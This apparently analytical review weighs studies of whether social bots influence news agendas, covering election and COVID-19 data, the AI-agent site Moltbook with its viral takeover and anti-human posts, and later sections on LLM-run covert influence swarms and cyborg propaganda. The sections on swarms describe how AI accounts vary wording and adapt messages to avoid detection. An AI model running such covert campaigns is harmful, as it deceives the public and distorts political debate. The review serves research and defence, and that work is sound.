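Chance would produce about five such results, and the article doesn't mention correcting for the number of tests. Each type of outlet had 33 tests, so chance would produce one or two positive results per type. Conservative outlets had two, but liberal outlets had six, which is harder to attribute to chance. If the topics were independent, at least one of the three types would have six or more positive results by chance in only about one study in 60. The topics were not fully independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests.

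The bots' posts and liberal coverage were probably linked, but this may be because both were responding to the same news. When Captain Crozier, a Navy officer, lost his command after pleading for help with an outbreak on his ship, bots could repost the news within minutes, while a news site might still be adding stories the next day. Centrist outlets covered the same events, but their coverage did not follow the bots' posts. That counts somewhat against this explanation, unless those outlets published most of their stories sooner.

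Duan and colleagues conclude that partisan outlets took up topics that suited their politics. This fits the stories about Trump's failures, but cooking tips have no obvious link to liberal politics. The researchers suggest that conservative outlets could present the subject of racism in their own way. That explanation is flexible enough to fit almost any list of topics, and the topic model can't test it because it measures how much an outlet wrote about racism, not what position it took.

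Newsrooms mostly didn't take up the topics that bots pushed hardest. Bots gave three topics more attention than any of the six outlets did: blaming China for the virus, vaccines, and a scandal over senators' share trading. Bot activity on these topics didn't predict coverage at any type of outlet. The article also names nine political topics that bots discussed more than other Twitter users did, but only one of them, Trump's response, is in the table. The tests relied on day-to-day changes, however, so they could have missed the influence of bots that pushed a subject at a steady rate.

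### Newspapers in Ohio and media accounts on Twitter

Two studies that used news outlets' tweets to measure how the press responded to bots found a weaker response. In *Social bots as agenda-builders*, Arceneaux, Anderson and colleagues (2026) examined Ohio's 2022 elections for governor and both houses of Congress. They collected 935,021 tweets posted between May and November by 32 campaign accounts, 47 newspaper accounts, 2,064 bots and members of the public who had used election keywords or hashtags. They sorted the tweets into 17 issues using lists of 333 words and phrases.

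Bots led the newspapers on one of 17 issues, about as many as chance would produce. They led the public on one issue and the campaigns on four.

Descriptions of this result differ. A summary of the paper calls the press essentially insulated from bots. In a release from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, *Social bots used in political campaigns can amplify messages and influence sentiment*, the researchers say that bots transferred issues and tone to the campaigns, the press and the public, with "noticeably weaker influence" on the press and public. The release opens with the claim that bots significantly shaped the election agenda, although the researchers call the impact moderate. The result of one issue in 17 better supports the summary's description of the press. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2025) warns that hyped results are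 widespread in this field, and anyone who read only the release's opening would have got an exaggerated idea of the findings.

A newspaper's tweets are also an imperfect record of its coverage. If an Ohio paper published five stories about energy after bots raised the subject, but its social media editor tweeted only about football and the weather, the study would find no response.

*Time Change in Agenda Setting* (Zhao and Zhang, 2023) examined 205,625 English-language tweets about the coronavirus from January 26 to February 1, 2020. It compared hourly posts by 15,929 bots, 1,291 media accounts and 74,413 other users. Media accounts' posts helped predict later posts by bots, but bots' posts did not detectably help predict later posts by media accounts (p = .25). Across 39 periods in which discussion rose and then fell, media accounts peaked first in 22, bots in 13 and other users in six,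 including ties.

This would make sense if many of the bots were reposting news, because media accounts had to publish stories before bots could repost them. Duan and colleagues had removed news organisations' tweets from their data, so they couldn't have observed this pattern.

### Whether other users followed the bots

Duan and colleagues found no sign that bots influenced the press indirectly, by getting people to talk about a subject that journalists then noticed. Bot activity didn't predict a rise in other users' posts on any of the 33 topics, and it predicted a fall on three: travel bans and lockdowns, cancelled sports, and criticism of wishful thinking about the virus.

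Other users' posts, by contrast, predicted more bot activity on ten topics. For example, a burst of human posts about panic shopping was associated with extra bot posts for ten days. Two of the ten results, on cancelled sports and travel bans, remain significant after a strict correction for all 264 tests in the study, so the best-supported finding is that bot activity followed human activity.

In Ohio, too, the bots seem to have done most of the following. The public led bots on eight of the 17 issues.

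Zhao and Zhang found the opposite. In their data, bots' posts helped predict the public's posts, but the public's did not detectably help predict the bots'. They estimate that the public's response to bots peaked after one hour and lasted nine, while its response to media accounts peaked after 12 hours and lasted 24. The media had more influence in the long run. In forecasts 20 hours ahead, media accounts explained 37 percent of the unpredicted variation in the public's posts, and bots 13 percent.

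The difference in timing could reconcile this result with Duan and colleagues' result. If bots raise the volume of discussion for nine hours, most of the effect will often be over before the next day begins, so a day-to-day comparison could easily miss it.

However, the one-hour figure may result from the order in which Zhao and Zhang listed the groups in their analysis. When bots and people both post more within the same hour, the usual method can't determine which group started, so it attributes the shared increase to the group listed first. Zhao and Zhang report that in the first period bots explained 18 percent of the unpredicted variation in the public's posts and media accounts explained exactly zero. The method produces this pattern when the researcher lists bots before the public and the media after it. If Zhao and Zhang had listed the media first, the media might have looked as fast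 as the bots.

The time of day may have affected the results too. Most people post less at night, so posts by different groups rise and fall together every day. This daily rhythm would tend to produce delays of 12 and 24 hours, and the article describes no adjustment for it.

The basic test of whether bots' posts helped to predict the public's posts doesn't depend on the order of the groups or the estimated delays. It gave a p-value of .026 for bots, compared with .006 for media accounts. The study ran six such tests on the overall discussion, and only the media result is below .0083, the threshold under a strict correction for six tests.

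Zhao and Zhang also suggest that bots slowed the media's influence on the public. When they removed bots from their model, the delay before the media's strongest effect fell from 12 hours to two. But the model with bots used the previous eight hours of posts, while the one without them used only the previous two, and a model that uses a shorter history will often put the largest effect sooner. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that bots slowed the media's influence.

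Bots mostly affected what the study calls concrete subjects, such as shortages of medical supplies, while media accounts led on abstract ones, such as case statistics and the actions of foreign governments. The division is debatable, because the study classes coughs and fevers as abstract and conspiracy theories as concrete. On narrower subjects like these, the responses to bots lasted four to 20 hours.

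Hospital waiting times would count as a concrete issue. If automated complaints about them set off a conversation that ended within a day, the local paper would learn of it only if its reporter happened to be looking at the time or one of the people in the conversation called.

### Tone and the campaigns

In Ohio, bots had a clearer effect on the tone of the campaigns' messages (attribute agenda-setting) than on which issues anyone discussed. When bots' tweets became more negative, the campaigns' tweets tended to become more negative afterwards. The same was true of positive tone, but the effect was about half as strong.

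Bots also led the campaigns on four of the 17 issues, where chance would produce about one. They led Republican campaigns on six issues and Democratic campaigns on three, but with so few issues, that difference could easily be luck. Campaigns also influenced what the bots discussed, and Senate and Democratic campaigns did so the most.

Philip Arceneaux, the study's lead author, said that bots had partly "elbowed the campaigns" into discussing issues more than they might have wanted to, according to Donaldson's *How bots influence Ohio elections on social media* (2026). Campaigns have good reasons to respond, since their staff probably read the replies to their posts and an unanswered accusation may look like an admission. A newspaper risks little by ignoring the same replies.

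The study can't show that the bots caused the change in tone, because bots and campaigns may have reacted to the same events at different speeds. The researchers measured tone with LIWC, a program that counts words from lists of positive and negative terms. Word counts can't reliably distinguish a candidate's attack on an opponent from remarks about flood victims, so some of the measured negativity may not have been hostile.

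Zhao and Zhang (2022), in *Issue Shifting and Attribute Salience*, found a similar effect on media accounts during the trade dispute between China and the United States. Media accounts strongly influenced which issues bots and the public discussed, but had less influence than either group on which aspects of an issue stood out. Bots influenced the negative tone of the media's posts and, as in the later coronavirus study, which issues the public discussed.

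Both studies suggest that bots can change the tone of a discussion more easily than they can change its subjects. They disagree about whose tone changes, because bots had no meaningful effect on the tone of Ohio's newspapers. The media accounts in a worldwide argument about tariffs may have been very different from the 47 Ohio papers. An outlet that comments on a dispute can also change its tone more than a local paper that posts headlines.

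Arceneaux and colleagues also compared the networks of issues that each group mentioned together. These networks were very similar in every month of the campaign, so the comparison can't show which group created the similarity. Every group may have picked up the same combinations of issues from the candidates' speeches and advertisements.

Bots that influence campaigns could still affect the press, because journalists get many of their story ideas from press releases. If complaints posted by bots lead a candidate for mayor to hold a press conference about the hospital, the local paper will probably send a reporter, who has no reason to look at the bots. Researchers who compared bot posts directly with newspaper coverage might find little connection, because the bots would have influenced the paper through the campaign, possibly with a delay of several days.

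### Twitter's changes in late 2022

*Social media bots influence political news coverage* (Singh, 2024, preliminary draft) compared news mentions of 382 members of Congress before and after disruptions to Twitter's API in late 2022 made it harder for many bots to operate. Mentions of members whose accounts had attracted more bots fell relative to those of other members, in online news and on most of the television channels examined.

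This comes closer to testing cause than the other studies do, but the midterm elections on November 8 are a serious alternative explanation. Singh measured bot activity in the two weeks on either side of the vote and found more of it around members in close races. Newspapers usually write a lot about a close race before polling day and much less afterwards, whether or not bots are active. The members who had attracted the most bots would then lose the most coverage, and that loss could look like an effect of the bots disappearing.

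Elon Musk had also taken over Twitter in October. Some users left, and journalists may have begun to rely on the platform less. If the members with many bots were also those whose news coverage depended most on Twitter, they would have lost coverage for this reason too. Looking only at senators whose seats were not up for election in 2022 would remove much of the midterm problem, but Musk's takeover would still be a possible explanation.

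### Shared topics in the 2020 election

Zhao and Nisbet (2024), in *Who is Spreading Misinformation?*, a conference draft, examined 926,845 tweets about claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election, including some that corrected the claims. The tweets date from November 1, 2020, to the inauguration on January 20, 2021. The researchers classed 9.3 percent of all the accounts as bots, and 33.2 percent of the 1,144 accounts that had posted at least 30 of the tweets.

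Bots, media accounts and other users all discussed the race, the courts, the attack on the Capitol and the news media. Attempts to overturn the result were a topic only for bots and media accounts, and the voting process was a topic only for bots and other users. Zhao and Nisbet conclude that groups that shared a topic might have influenced each other.

The data don't show whether they did, because the study compared lists of topics without testing which group raised each one first. Groups can also share a topic because they are all reacting to the same event, as they were with the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Zhao and Nisbet say the next step would be an analysis over time.

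The study also had few media tweets to compare. Its 29 media accounts had posted only 78, which the software divided into 18 groups averaging about four tweets each. A few posts may therefore have determined whether overturning the result counted as a media topic. The study has better evidence that bots were very active in this discussion and that major media accounts mostly stayed out of it.

Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Who Leads? Who Follows?*, examined agenda-setting by media, bots and the public in South Korea's 2022 presidential election. The journal has since retracted the article, so it shouldn't count as evidence for or against the influence of bots.

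### Why the findings conflict

Four of the studies tested influence over time and included both the public and the media.

| Study | Did the public follow bots? | Did the media follow bots? | Influence on tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, COVID-19 | No | Liberal outlets on six topics of 33, conservative on two, centrist on none | Not tested |
| Arceneaux and colleagues, Ohio | On one issue of 17 | On one issue of 17 | On campaigns, mainly negative |
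| Zhao and Zhang, coronavirus | Yes, for about nine hours | Not in the overall discussion | Not tested |
| Zhao and Zhang, trade dispute | Yes | In negative tone | On media accounts, negative |

The findings about the media conflict less than they appear to. Only Duan and colleagues measured articles on news sites, and only they separated partisan outlets from others. Editors at a partisan site who want material against an opponent may respond to bots when editors at a local newspaper don't. If so, a study that grouped all media together could miss the response. But evidence from two liberal sites during one pandemic is not enough to establish a general rule.

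The disagreement about the public is more serious because it concerns the direction of influence. The studies measured different things and used different units of time. The coronavirus study by Zhao and Zhang counted all posts about the virus, so it mainly tested whether people talked more about the virus after bots did. Duan and colleagues examined 33 topics related to the virus. Bots could in principle raise the total number of posts for a few hours without changing which of the 33 topics people preferred.

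The studies may also define bots differently. Zhao and Zhang classed any account that scored above 3 out of 5 on Botometer as a bot, and 16.7 percent of accounts did. Zhao and Nisbet tried a cutoff of 3 and checked a small sample by hand. They judged about 70 percent of the accounts scoring between 3 and 3.9 to be more like people, so they raised their cutoff to 4. If Zhao and Zhang's data were similar, many of the "bots" that led the public in the first week of the pandemic were people who posted a lot.

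The Ohio study used a different detector, Tweetbotornot. Zhao and Nisbet cite a comparison of three detection methods in which Botometer was more reliable than Tweetbotornot. Detection errors could have hidden the bots' influence on Ohio's newspapers, or made campaigns seem to follow bots when they were following angry voters. Running both detectors on the same tweets would show how much the results depend on the choice of detector.

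The results are more consistent with repost bots having a modest influence on the press and the public than a strong one. In the two studies that examined many separate issues, bots mostly followed the public, and in the coronavirus study they followed media accounts. Bots seemed to lead the media only on a few topics or in tone.

### Accounts that use language models

These four studies used data from before ChatGPT's launch, so the bots they studied were mostly simpler than current ones. Arceneaux told Donaldson that he thinks the problem has grown as AI has matured. This is an informed opinion rather than a finding, because his data end in November 2022.

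INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* describes a more recent study of CommentRobot, an AI-powered account that comments on users' posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform. The researchers analysed more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users from January 2024, focusing on each user's first encounter with the bot. They also ran a randomised experiment with 348 active users. The bot's comments increased engagement with the posts but did not make users more active overall.

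These results are evidence about visibility. A post with more engagement is easier for a journalist to find, but we can't tell from them whether any journalist covered a subject because of it. The researchers also warn that poorly targeted or low-quality comments may be less effective, so an operator may gain little from adding more.

Bots that write their own posts may not follow the public as closely as repost bots do. A repost bot needs someone else's message to repeat, so it usually takes up a subject after someone else has raised it. An account that uses a language model can raise a subject nobody has mentioned and then answer the people who reply. It can also name a candidate and respond to their latest speech in whatever tone its operator chooses. If campaigns did become more negative in response to simple bots in 2022, they may be the first to react to these accounts.

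## Moltbook: a stream written by AI agents that became news

Moltbook is a discussion site that copies Reddit's design, but only AI agents can post and people can only read. It opened on January 28, 2026, and within days its agents made international headlines for founding a religion and writing manifestos against humanity. Moltbook's agents write their own posts, so the site is a better test than repost bots of whether software can get its own topics into the news.

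### How agents post and how many there are

Anyone can add an agent to Moltbook by pointing it at a public instruction file, which tells it how to register. The owner then usually confirms their link to the agent with a post on social media. According to *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026), the agent then reads the feed on a schedule and may post, comment or vote without anyone approving each action. The owner's main control is a persona file that describes the agent's identity, interests and style.

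Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million agents by February 2, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), and 2.6 million by February 12. These counts greatly exaggerate the number of independent participants. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected and learned from it that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that only about 185,000 agents had ever been active, 7 percent of the number registered by mid-February.

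Activity on Moltbook peaked early. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that posts in the 100 largest communities peaked at 44,566 on February 7, then declined sharply. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) found that the site still had about 13,500 posts a day between April 19 and May 3. Only 3,479 accounts wrote them, whereas 12,029 agents had been active on January 31 alone. The later counts may be too low because Moltbook restricted its API after February 10, which *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) says made the site harder to observe.

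### How the news covered it

Screenshots of the strangest posts spread quickly on social media. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", and the price of a related cryptocurrency token rose by 1,800 percent. On February 2, Nigel Pereira's *Moltbook* (2026) covered mock religions, jokes about "selling your human" and comparisons with Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. The same day, van Eeden's *Is Moltbook the Next Privacy Issue?* (2026) focused on privacy and control.

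*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Lingyao Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Post* article from January 31 that introduced Moltbook as a platform exclusively for AI. On February 6, *MIT Technology Review* dismissed the site as "peak AI theater." Two days later the *Post* reported that the bots' talk of a takeover in 2047 looked like a big troll by humans, and on February 10 *Forbes* ran an article about humans directing the bots. These are a few headlines that researchers happened to cite, not a sample of the coverage, but they suggest that exposing the hoax kept Moltbook in the news for another week.

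### What the agents wrote about

Lingyao Li and colleagues obtained 122,438 posts from the site's first week. They kept the English posts with titles longer than one word, used software to sort the remaining 106,136 titles into 150 clusters, and grouped the clusters into six themes by hand.

| Theme | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Consciousness and agents' identity | 30.9% |
| Code and technical infrastructure | 22.0% |
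| Crypto tokens and trading | 18.0% |
| Greetings and community rituals | 15.7% |
| Security threats | 8.0% |
| Helping humans | 5.4% |

Dube and colleagues found less introspection in a later, larger sample of 361,605 posts up to February 18. Science and technology made up 28.0 percent of posts with a substantive topic, economy and finance 22.8 percent, and philosophy and opinion 10.3 percent. They also classified each topic by whom it was about. Topics about agents' own identity, abilities or experiences accounted for 21.3 percent of posts, and topics with no clear link to either agents or people accounted for 62.9 percent.

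The two studies probably differ because the consciousness theme in the first was very broad. It included posts about collecting upvotes and a manifesto on cooperation between machines. Roughly a fifth to a third of the posts were about the agents themselves, depending on what one counts. That is a large share, but a reader who opened a post at random would have been more likely to find one about code or tokens than one about an agent's inner life.

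Most posts were neutral in tone. Lingyao Li and colleagues classed 64.7 percent of posts as neutral, 25.4 percent as positive and 9.9 percent as negative. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) examined about 232,000 posts from the first 12 days and classed 66.6 percent as neutral. Anger was the strongest emotion in only 63 of those posts. In November, *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) found Moltbook's threads positive and low in toxicity, but with a narrower range of ideas than human threads on Reddit.

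Estimates of how common fear is in Moltbook posts vary widely. Fear made up 40 percent of the posts that expressed any emotion in the study by Dube and colleagues, but only about 9 percent in the one by Lingyao Li and colleagues, although both seem to have used the same kind of emotion classifier. The samples cover different periods, which may explain some of the gap. A journalist could have accurately cited the 40 percent figure in a headline about frightened machines, but I would not rely on either estimate.

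### Who got the attention

The top 10 percent of posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes, according to a study by Pengcheng Wang and colleagues that Lingyao Li and colleagues cite.

Some other samples show less inequality in votes. Researchers often measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every post gets the same number of votes and close to 1 if a single post gets them all. If a tenth of posts get 96.64 percent of the votes, the coefficient must be at least 0.87. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports 0.78 for posts, and *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) reports 0.68 in a sample of 28,683, but an early count of nearly 100,000 posts gave 0.98. Votes were very unequal in all of these samples, but the 96.64 percent figure shouldn't be taken as typical of the site.

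Votes are also a doubtful measure of what agents prefer. The account with the most karma (its running total of votes) had 235,000 points from four posts. *Form Without Function* concludes that such accounts got their karma from outside rather than by taking part. It also found almost no relation between a post's length and its votes. In the smaller sample, though, long posts averaged 15.8 upvotes and short ones 3.0, so content may have mattered at some times or in some parts of the site.

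A small share of agents also wrote much of the content on Moltbook. Goyal and colleagues compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities of the same name, such as philosophy and trading, over the same two weeks. The most active 1 percent of authors wrote 47.7 percent of the posts and comments on Moltbook and 13.5 percent on Reddit. One agent wrote 4,219 posts and comments in that period. When a journalist reported that "the agents" were discussing a topic, a handful of accounts may have written most of the discussion.

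The agents rarely held conversations. The median post in the first week received two comments, and Dube and colleagues found that 94.7 percent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. They classed nearly half of all comments as greetings, promotion or stock phrases that added nothing. For a while, four accounts, which Ning Li attributes to a single operator, wrote 32 percent of the site's comments, often within seconds of one another. Their share fell to 0.5 percent after Moltbook intervened.

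### Telling scheduled posts from prompted ones

Ning Li used the agents' schedules to estimate how much of this activity people had prompted. Agents that run on OpenClaw, the software behind most of Moltbook, wake at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, but its owner can break the pattern by telling it to post immediately.

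The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Suppose an agent's posts are 4, 4, 8 and 4 hours apart. The average gap is 5 hours and the standard deviation is about 1.7, so the CoV is 0.35. Another agent's posts have gaps of 12 minutes, 18 minutes, 30 minutes and 11 hours. Its average gap is 3 hours, but the standard deviation is 4.6 and the CoV is 1.5. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

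Li classified 15.3 percent of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced and the rest as in between. Li then looked for the first post on each of six viral subjects, including consciousness, hostility to humans and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. None of these first posts came from a clearly autonomous agent. Li concludes that people overwhelmingly drove the viral stories.

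The conclusion may well be right, but the timing evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because an agent can decide not to post when it wakes. If it posts at random on a fraction p of its wake-ups, its CoV will be about √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time has a CoV of about 0.71, which puts it in the unclear middle group even if no human ever intervenes. Only agents that post on more than three-quarters of their wake-ups would count as autonomous.

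An outage can push the score above 1.0, which skipping alone can't do. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours until February 3. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, apart from that gap, would score 1.02 and count as human-influenced. With only 20 posts, it would score about 1.5. The method description in Ning Li's earlier version, dated February 7, doesn't mention removing the gap. If Li left it in, the method would have misclassified many of the most regular agents that were active before and after the outage.

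The method can also classify posts as autonomous when a person chose their subject. Someone can schedule prompts every four hours, or write "preach the Church of Molt" into the persona file and let the agent post on its own. In either case, the timing would look autonomous.

Li's main check on the method comes from the same outage. All agents lost their login tokens, so their owners had to reconnect them by hand, and 87.7 percent of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Attentive owners would produce this pattern, but so would the long gap in posting if it stayed in the data. The 36.9 percent seems to come from the earlier version of the analysis, since the newer one puts the overall share at 54.8 percent. The other checks give little support, because promotional language and throwaway owner accounts were associated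 with irregular timing in the earlier version but had no detectable relation to it in the larger sample.

There were only six viral subjects. If each had started with a randomly chosen agent, and 15.3 percent of agents were autonomous, there would be about a 37 percent chance that none of the six came from an autonomous one. In the earlier version, the first hostile post came from an agent in the middle group, and two of the other originators hadn't posted enough to classify. Li found the originators by searching for keywords, and the first "consciousness" post was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. It may have had nothing to do with the screenshots that people later shared.

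Other evidence of human involvement is stronger. The news site 404 Media found that the exposed database let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots could be traced to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook. Brach and colleagues cite research showing that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, although some agents may run only while their owner's computer is on.

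People probably created or encouraged much of what became famous on Moltbook, but nobody can say how much. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* points out that the site doesn't record whether an owner drafted or edited a post.

### What an agent has in front of it when it writes

Even a post that nobody prompted depends on text that people wrote. A language model generates its next words from its context window, the text available to it at that moment. Dube and colleagues examined the context window that OpenClaw assembles for one representative agent. Before anything from the feed was added, it held about 25,300 tokens, or word fragments, of instructions, tool descriptions and personal files. A typical 200-token post by another agent would make up less than 1 percent of the total.

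The personal files present the agent as a character with an uncertain identity. They include the line "You're becoming someone", and another line says that the agent wakes up fresh each session and that the files are its memory. Human writing contains a lot about memory loss and death, so it isn't surprising that a model trained on it continues with those themes when given these files. *When Agents Talk* (2026) similarly describes the typical agent as a programmable persona whose creator determines its beliefs, style and topics, though the creator may still leave much of this to the agent.

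Moltbook also gives agents instructions, which they fetch again each time they wake, so the company can change the behaviour of a large part of the site by editing one file. The instructions tell agents to upvote generously and to put engagement ahead of writing new posts, which may be why the first week's data contain 305 upvotes for every downvote. They also suggest subjects, such as life as an agent or something the agent did to help "your human". Agents had been reading that wording when they wrote "my human", a phrase that appeared in 17.2 percent of posts before the outage and that some reporters found charming or sinister.

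Dube and colleagues infer from this that the files largely determine what agents write. But text that takes up a small share of the context window can still have a large effect. A 20-word question at the end of a long contract determines what a lawyer's answer is about, and a reply on Moltbook may depend on the post above it in the same way. The researchers matched features of the software to patterns in the posts, but didn't test the effect of changing the files. An easy test would be to run copies of one agent with different persona files and the same feed, then with the same file and different feeds.

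If the files matter this much, a count of what agents post mostly measures the choices of their owners, the site and the companies that trained the models. An owner with 88 agents could write into every persona file that the agent worries about waiting times at a particular hospital. The agents would then raise the subject in their own words, on schedule, for weeks. Li's method would probably class many of them as autonomous, and a reporter who found the posts might write that AI agents had become concerned about the hospital, even though one person had set the agenda.

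### Whether the agents' topics reached the news

No study appears to have compared the topics agents posted about most with the topics of the posts featured in news stories. Such a study would be fairly simple. Researchers would collect the news articles about Moltbook from January and February, list every post that an article quoted or showed, and sort these posts into the same six themes used for the site as a whole. They would also need to sort the most upvoted posts and the screenshots that spread on X.

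Suppose posts about tokens and code made up 40 percent of all posts, 35 percent of the most upvoted, 5 percent of those shared as screenshots and 5 percent of those quoted in the news. The people who shared screenshots would then have done most of the selecting, and reporters would have followed their choices. If these topics instead made up about 40 percent of the posts quoted in the news, the agents' mix of topics would seem to have reached the news mostly unchanged. The researchers should check that each quoted post existed and exclude articles that only report on the site's security.

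The available figures suggest that people were highly selective about which posts they gave attention to. Posts that Ning Li identified by keyword as hostile to humans made up 0.43 percent of posts before the outage and 0.14 percent after it, yet they were among the main things the site became known for. Posts about tokens, trading and code made up 40 percent of the first week's total. Consciousness is the exception, because it was both the most common theme and a favourite of the press. But the persona files and the site's suggestions push agents towards that subject, so its popularity is poor evidence that the agents came to prioritise it themselves.

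There is clearer evidence of outside news influencing Moltbook. In their spring sample, Cha and Kim found agents posting about events such as court rulings on AI, security breaches and new benchmarks. These posts got between 27 and 60 percent more comments than others, though the news may not have caused the difference, since the agents that post it may be popular anyway. Some posts used an event to claim that AI agents as a group were owed something or under threat. Only 26 of the 227 authors examined ever made such a claim, and two of them wrote 44 percent of the claims, but a reader could easily have taken these posts for the mood of the whole site. Even the figure of 26 may be too high, because a language model identified the claims and a second model confirmed only 38 percent of those in a sample.

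Newspapers, technology magazines and famous engineers discussed Moltbook for at least two weeks, and researchers were still publishing studies of it in November. This is evidence that machine-generated discourse can attract coverage when the discourse itself is the novelty. It's much less clear that the agents' own priorities reached the news, because people were heavily involved in writing the posts, choosing the screenshots and deciding which ones to cover.

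Nobody seems to have measured whether the coverage changed public concern. The token's price shows that some speculators were paying attention, but they may have cared only about the price. To measure a change in public concern, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people about the country's biggest problems in mid-January and again in February, and record which of them had seen stories about Moltbook. The direction of any effect is also hard to guess. A reader who saw only the takeover stories might have become more worried about AI, while one who kept reading until February 10 might have stopped taking the subject seriously.

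## Campaigns and controversies credited to bots since 2025

Moltbook's agents posted openly as software, but covert campaigns use similar language models to run accounts presented as human. Since 2025, platforms, AI companies and monitoring firms have said that fake accounts played a part in several public controversies.

An account's influence on the agenda depends partly on when it begins posting about a topic. In the hospital example, bots start the topic if they complain about waiting times before anyone else discusses them. They enlarge it if a dozen patients have already complained and the bots make that look like hundreds. If they begin after newspapers have covered the story, they can at most prolong it or change its tone.

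### What language models add

Language models let covert accounts vary their wording and answer replies at almost no extra cost per message. In 2023 the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* described more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts and reply to one another. AI-text detection software couldn't distinguish them from human accounts, although their coordination still revealed them.

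Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) write in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, that coordination may also become harder to spot. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, and adapt to responses with little human oversight.

People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms of AI agents could exploit this. A swarm could post in a parents' group, a nurses' forum and a neighbourhood page, raising concerns about a local hospital in terms that suit each audience. Someone who saw all three would think that separate communities shared the same worry. The agents could also test many versions of a message, keep those that drew a response, and stay active for months. Schroeder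 and colleagues think this could overcome the limits of human-run campaigns such as the Internet Research Agency's, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout in 2016.

Much of this is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues say the harm will depend on how platforms and governments respond. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) also warns against applying "swarm" to ordinary botnets, or to campaigns in which people direct the accounts and AI only helps with the writing. By that standard, none of the operations in OpenAI's 2026 threat reports is clearly a swarm, because people wrote the prompts and managed the work.

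Campaigns can also spread machine-written messages through real supporters' accounts instead of fake ones. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls this cyborg propaganda. A campaign uses an app to send its supporters an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. A language model writes a different message for each supporter in that person's usual style, and the supporter posts it with a couple of taps. The campaign then uses software to track the public response and help choose its next instruction.

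Parts of this system are already on sale. Kunst and colleagues cite an investigation of LogiVote, a platform that writes a unique comment for each user to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. This shows that campaigns are buying the tool, but not that it has changed any agenda. As with writing assistants, a reporter who checked the posts would find real people, but wouldn't see that one office had chosen their subject. Kunst and colleagues also consider a more favorable view, in which ordinary people pool their influence as workers do in a union. That view is easier to accept if the public can see who gives the instructions.

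### Reach is harder to get than text

One objection to all this is that propagandists were short of readers, and a language model only gives them more text, which they always had enough of.

The best evidence for the objection comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. An account with more than 600,000 followers posted the most viewed tweet, which got over 150,000 views. An account with 827 followers posted the least viewed, which got 57. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the AI-written text.

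Six tweets are a small sample, and nobody assigned them to accounts at random. Follower counts don't fully explain the gap, since the larger account got about 250 views per thousand followers and the smaller one about 70. The larger account's followers may also have been more active, or X's ranking may have favoured it. Still, text of similar origin got about 2,600 times as many views on one account as on another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that good text is enough to get attention.

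Believers in swarms can answer that agents will build their own followings over time, and some operators are trying to make this happen. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes work reports in which Chinese operators planned believable everyday personas for Facebook, with advertising to widen their audience and backup accounts in case the platform caught them. There's no sign yet that they succeeded. Finding an audience is easier for cyborg propaganda, because its participants already have friends and followers. If 5,000 supporters have 200 followers each, one instruction could reach up to a million accounts, or fewer if those followers overlap.

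### The Breakout Scale

Investigators often rate an operation's spread from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published at the Brookings Institution in 2020. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its own activity. A Category 3 operation has reached several communities on several platforms, and a Category 4 operation has reached mainstream media. Category 6 operations prompt a policy response or a call to violence.

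OpenAI gave these ratings in three reports in 2026, the latest of which was *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

| Operation | Rating | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", criticism of US trade and technology policy, likely from China | 1 | Posts on X with little or no engagement |
| International Burke Institute, a dubious think tank promoted from Russia | Low 3 | Five platforms, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers on most of its Telegram channels |
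| "Fish Food", content for the Rybar network | High 3 | X and Telegram, including a channel with 1.4 million subscribers |
| "No Bell", criticism of the US and its allies in Africa, likely from Russia | Low 4 | Articles on African news sites |
| "Trolling Stone", defence of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Low 4 | Articles on regional Argentine news sites |

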